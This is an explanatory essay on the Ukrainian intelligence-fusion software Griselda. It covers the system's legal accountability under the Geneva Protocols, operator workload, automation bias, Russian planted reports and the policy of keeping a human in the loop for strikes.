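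In March 2024 Shamrai told Lebedeva that nothing like Griselda existed on the foreign market. He had talked to NATO officers whose systems were designed to answer questions about clans and local influence in places like Afghanistan. Palantir was already analysing intelligence for Ukraine by then, so he was probably overstating the difference. Two years later Teplukhin, speaking for G-Next, said it would be an exaggeration to claim that the company had no competitors. He saw an opening in Europe because some governments do not want their sensitive data on American infrastructure.

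Avengers and Clarity are less of a threat to Griselda than Palantir is, because they turn images into the kind of report that Griselda was built to combine with others. Its more serious Ukrainian rival may be Delta, which has far more users and now includes its own tools for analysing video. Shamrai complained to Aniskina that a soldier had to carry four separate systems, including Delta, and he wanted Griselda to connect them. The state now has much the same ambition. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that AI systems would soon merge into a single network overseeing the battlefield.

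Teplukhin doubts that one "operating system of war" will ever dominate, and thinks relying on one would be too dangerous. Shamrai made a similar case for backup systems. Both men had a commercial reason to say so, but the argument is sound, since a successful attack on a single shared network could blind every unit. But backup systems cost money, and the army would have to keep training people to use them.

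It isn't clear whether Griselda itself is still part of this competition. Aniskina's May 2025 study is the last detailed account of its use. In March 2026, Teplukhin spoke of Russian attempts to copy it but did not name any Ukrainian unit still using it. If G-Next's platform was developed from Griselda, the software may be in service under the newer name.

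## Who is accountable when Griselda's output leads to a strike?

The commander who orders a strike is legally accountable for it, and so is the Ukrainian state. Griselda's team carries very little legal responsibility because it only supplies information. Shamrai told Lebedeva that the team has no influence on the military's decisions and never learns what they are. He presented this as deliberate, since the team includes civilians and already has access to a lot of sensitive information.

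There is a good case for this arrangement. A commander knows things a software team does not, such as where Ukrainian patrols are and which weapons are available. If the developers also had a say, each side could assume the other had done the checking. It also helps security that the team does not know which strikes Ukraine has approved, because a hacker who broke into Griselda would not find a list of them.

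But "no influence" is too strong, because an operator who rejects a report removes a possible target before any officer sees it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published a more general version of this point in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026). The paper argues that decision-support systems, which are software that informs human decisions without carrying them out, shape what commanders can foresee, compare and justify.

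A more practical problem is that the people who could fix Griselda's mistakes may never learn of them. Suppose a unit acts on a Griselda report and shells a cultural centre, then finds that displaced families were living there. The unit would know that the report was wrong, but Griselda's operators might go on trusting the report's source. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, recommends that armed forces review how such systems performed after use and suspend any that show problems until they are fixed and retested. Ukraine could do some of this without giving up secrecy, since a unit could tell the operators whether a report proved accurate without saying whether it had fired.

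The commander may not be able to see how Griselda's team checked a report, either. A symbol on Delta's map could be based on a satellite image, an intercept and a resident's message, or on the message alone. The developers have not said publicly how much of this information users can see. The ICRC wants users to be able to see how old the underlying data is and how much weight the system gave it, so that they can challenge the result.

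Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, discuss the "many hands" problem, in which so many people shape an outcome that it is hard to say who caused it. A mistaken strike based on Griselda could involve a resident, a programmer, an operator, a headquarters officer and a gun crew, all of whom acted in good faith.

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a wrongful strike to Griselda. This is weak evidence of a good record, because an investigator would need to follow a report from Griselda through Delta to a particular unit, using records that are presumably secret. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls for rules that would make such systems traceable and oblige states to disclose any harm they cause.

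### The commander's duty to verify

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Ukraine and Russia. Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Griselda's checks can help a commander meet these duties, but the commander remains responsible for them.

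How much checking is feasible before a strike depends on the circumstances. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Griselda's reports appear on Delta's map, where nearby drone crews can see them and fly over to confirm them. If a drone is free and the target is a barracks that will still be there tomorrow, a commander could hardly claim that a second look was impossible. A rocket launcher that will drive off in minutes leaves less time to check, but it is also much harder to mistake for something civilian.

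Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about the person's status. Article 52 has a similar rule for buildings that normally have a civilian use, so it would apply to the cultural centre in Shamrai's example. Neither article gives a percentage at which doubt ends.

An operator and a commander can reasonably require different levels of confidence. An operator might pass on a report that is 64% likely to be true because somebody can investigate it further, but it would be very hard to defend firing on a cultural centre at that level of confidence. The danger is that an officer mistakes an approved report for a verified target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of this kind of error, in which states let probabilistic outputs replace legal assessment.

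*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates. The paper is about autonomous weapons, but Griselda also does some of this narrowing. A commander who receives only the remaining candidates may think most of the legal work is done, even though Griselda's operators have judged only whether the reports are believable.

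Even a confirmed barracks may have families living next door, so a commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, an academic article on decision-support systems, argues that commanders must take every available precaution before and during this weighing. Griselda probably helps less here, because its purpose is to find Russian forces. Shamrai's operators look at what surrounds a reported position, but he does not mention any estimate of how many civilians are nearby.

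If a commander skipped a feasible check and civilians died, Ukraine would be responsible under Article 91 and might owe compensation. The commander would not necessarily be a war criminal, since Article 85 makes an attack on civilians a grave breach only if it is committed wilfully. "Wilfully" is usually taken to include recklessness but not ordinary carelessness. If the commander did everything feasible and the report was still wrong, there may have been no violation, in which case the victims' families could hold nobody responsible under the protocol.

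### Legal review of the software

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Griselda is not a weapon, so the question is whether it counts as a means of warfare.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that decision-support systems need an Article 36 review if they directly affect a force's ability to attack. One of his examples is Gospel, an Israeli system that combines data to identify buildings as possible targets, which he thinks needs a review even though people make the final decisions. He excludes software that only maps terrain. By this test, Griselda's target reports would bring it under Article 36, although its general descriptions of an area might not on their own.

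The ICRC also wants states to review systems that influence how weapons are used, but the law is unsettled. Blanchard and Bruun note that states have not dealt with the question systematically. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Compliance is poor even for ordinary weapons. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, although more than 170 have joined the protocol.

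Ukraine does not appear to have published a legal review of Griselda, though there may have been one, since states usually keep these reviews secret. It is more concerning that units were using Griselda before it had completed state registration, which would have been a natural time for a lawyer to examine it. Buchan accepts that a field commander with a legal adviser can sometimes carry out a review, but doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to assess complex AI. He also argues that a material change to a system calls for a new review. Griselda has gained new data sources and closed versions for particular units since 2022, and some of those changes could be material.

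### Civilians who report positions

Griselda began with a bot that invited civilians to report Russian troops, which could put those civilians at legal risk. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. According to a 2009 ICRC guide, parts of which some states dispute, this can include passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces. General information about the enemy is normally too remote from any particular attack to count.

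A resident who reports a launcher while it is firing may therefore be taking a direct part in hostilities, while one who mentions that soldiers moved into the village last week probably is not. Neither can know how the military will use the message. Any loss of protection would end soon after the message was sent. Russian forces could still arrest and try the sender, but they could not lawfully shoot the person on the spot. They also could not lawfully treat everyone holding a phone as an informer, because Article 50 requires them to presume civilian status in case of doubt.

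The same rule could affect Griselda's civilian operators, since the ICRC guide also covers people who analyse tactical intelligence for attacking forces. The founders enrolled in a territorial defence formation in 2022, so they probably had military status. The position of a civilian employee who approves live target reports is less certain. Operators never learn whether an attack follows, which weakens their connection to any attack but may not remove that connection.

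### Three and a half minutes per target

Euromaidan Press reported in October 2023 that Griselda produced over 25,000 targets a month, which would have left two operators little time for each one. Two people on duty around the clock for a 30-day month have 86,400 minutes between them, or about three minutes and 27 seconds for each of 25,000 targets.

The calculation assumes that operators never take breaks, that reports arrive at a steady rate, that one operator handles each target and that operators spend no time on reports that turn out to be useless. It also assumes that the two-person shifts Shamrai described in 2024 were already in place in 2023. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

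| Change | Time per report |
|---|---|
| No change | 3 min 27 s |
| Breaks and handovers take a fifth of each shift | 2 min 46 s |
| Both operators check every report | 1 min 44 s |
| Half of the reports arrive in the busiest quarter of the month's hours | 1 min 44 s in those hours |
| Operators reject three reports for each one they approve | 52 s |

Rejected reports make the largest difference here.

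Shamrai says that the process often takes a few seconds, much less than any time in the table. This could be sensible if it leaves more time for harder reports. Operators who spent ten seconds on each of the easiest three quarters of 25,000 reports would have about 13 minutes for each of the others. That is long enough to read the original message and look for a satellite image, but usually not to get a drone over the site. It is unknown whether operators divide their time this way.

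Some errors are also hard to catch from the operator's screen. Teplukhin told CSIS that Griselda's AI transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, analyses their meaning and picks out important details. He estimated that this cuts human labour by 99%. If the software gets the name of a village wrong, the transcript may still look sensible. An operator would have to listen to the recording to notice, and one long conversation could take up the whole three and a half minutes.

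### Trusting the machine too much

People who check a machine's output often accept it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors if doing so took extra effort or if they already viewed AI favourably. A Griselda operator with a long queue also has to do more work to correct a report than to approve it.

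Automation bias may be weaker among people who know and care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. The studies that did find bias in similar conditions found much less of it. Griselda's operators have a strong reason to care about the task, but their few hours of training do not make them experts.

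The closest military evidence is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust in the algorithm.

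This is encouraging, but it doesn't easily apply to Griselda. The cadets took a survey of about 12 minutes, without the pressure of a real war, and had far more military training than Griselda's operators need. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

Earlier research found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If this applies to Griselda, operators may check less carefully as it improves. The team could test for this by slipping known false reports into the queue and counting how many the operators catch, as airports do with luggage screeners.

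Too little trust is also dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Teaching operators to distrust the software in general would therefore be a mistake.

Officers who receive the reports can also show automation bias. An officer may trust a report because an operator approved it, even though the operator approved it quickly, expecting an officer to look at it later. The report may then get little scrutiny from either of them. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, which covers Ukraine's front line, warns that operators may start to "rubber-stamp" recommendations as they arrive faster and in greater numbers.

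### Planted reports

Shamrai does not say whether any of Russia's early attempts to draw Ukrainian fire onto civilian sites succeeded. A successful attempt would have killed Ukrainian civilians and allowed Russia to blame Ukraine.

Russian deception would not release Ukraine from its obligations to civilians, including the precautions in Article 57, because under Article 51 those obligations apply even when the other side violates its own. A commander who had good reason to believe a planted report might still have acted lawfully. But the Ukrainian military has known about this tactic since 2022, so relying on a single unconfirmed message about a civilian building would be hard to excuse.

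Griselda's cross-checking is a real defence against false reports, and the ICRC similarly recommends that users compare a system's output with all other reasonably available intelligence. The developers' rule against holding data on Ukrainian positions is also sound, but it does not protect civilians from a false report.

Cross-checking works less well if the deception is physical. Russian forces use inflatable tanks and imitation artillery, according to CSIS, so a resident could report a fake gun in good faith, and satellite and drone images could appear to confirm it. Striking a decoy would usually waste ammunition, but it could kill people if the decoy were beside an occupied house.

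Delta, the system that receives Griselda's reports, is also a target for deception. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances* reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's claim that Russia manipulates the picture in Delta to suggest advances that have not happened. An officer who checks a Griselda report against Delta could therefore be comparing it with another false report. The ICRC warns that when several systems feed one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole process.

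Verifying who sends reports would make it harder to plant false ones. Users of ePPO, a Ukrainian app for reporting missiles and drones, must first confirm their identity through a government app, CSIS notes. The same requirement would be riskier for people reporting from occupied territory, because Russia could use a leaked list of names to arrest them.

### Human approval and speed

Ukraine's stated policy is to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve a combat decision before anyone carries it out. Yurii Myronenko, the Defence Ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that AI may detect a target and recommend attacking it, but the operator decides, by which he means the person controlling the weapon. Approval by a Griselda operator would not satisfy the policy, because Griselda's operators approve reports, not strikes.

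The policy seems to rest more on practice than on detailed law. CSIS found no formal Ukrainian definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons. It also expects that people may in future supervise systems from a greater distance.

Danylo Tsvok, the head of the ministry's AI centre, said in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026) that Ukraine is not seeking fully autonomous combat systems. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Defense AI Center A1* quotes him saying the same, adding that people must keep control of final decisions. But in June he told Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. He asked how people would keep up and did not propose removing them. Still, if Russia's systems became faster, Ukrainian commanders would be under strong pressure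 to shorten or skip human checks.

The ICRC recommends "tactical patience" and suggests that armed forces deliberately slow down at some points to leave time for thought. Speed makes sense when the target is a rocket launcher, but a strike on a barracks can wait for more checks, so Ukraine would lose little by adopting a rule that based the depth of checking on the type of target.

Tsvok also told UNITED24 Media that Ukraine needs explainable AI, which can show why it proposes a course of action. For Griselda, a useful explanation could simply list the types of source behind a report, how recent each was, whether they were independent and what the operator changed, without naming an informant. A commander would then know whether the barracks on the map was based on three kinds of evidence or on one person's message.
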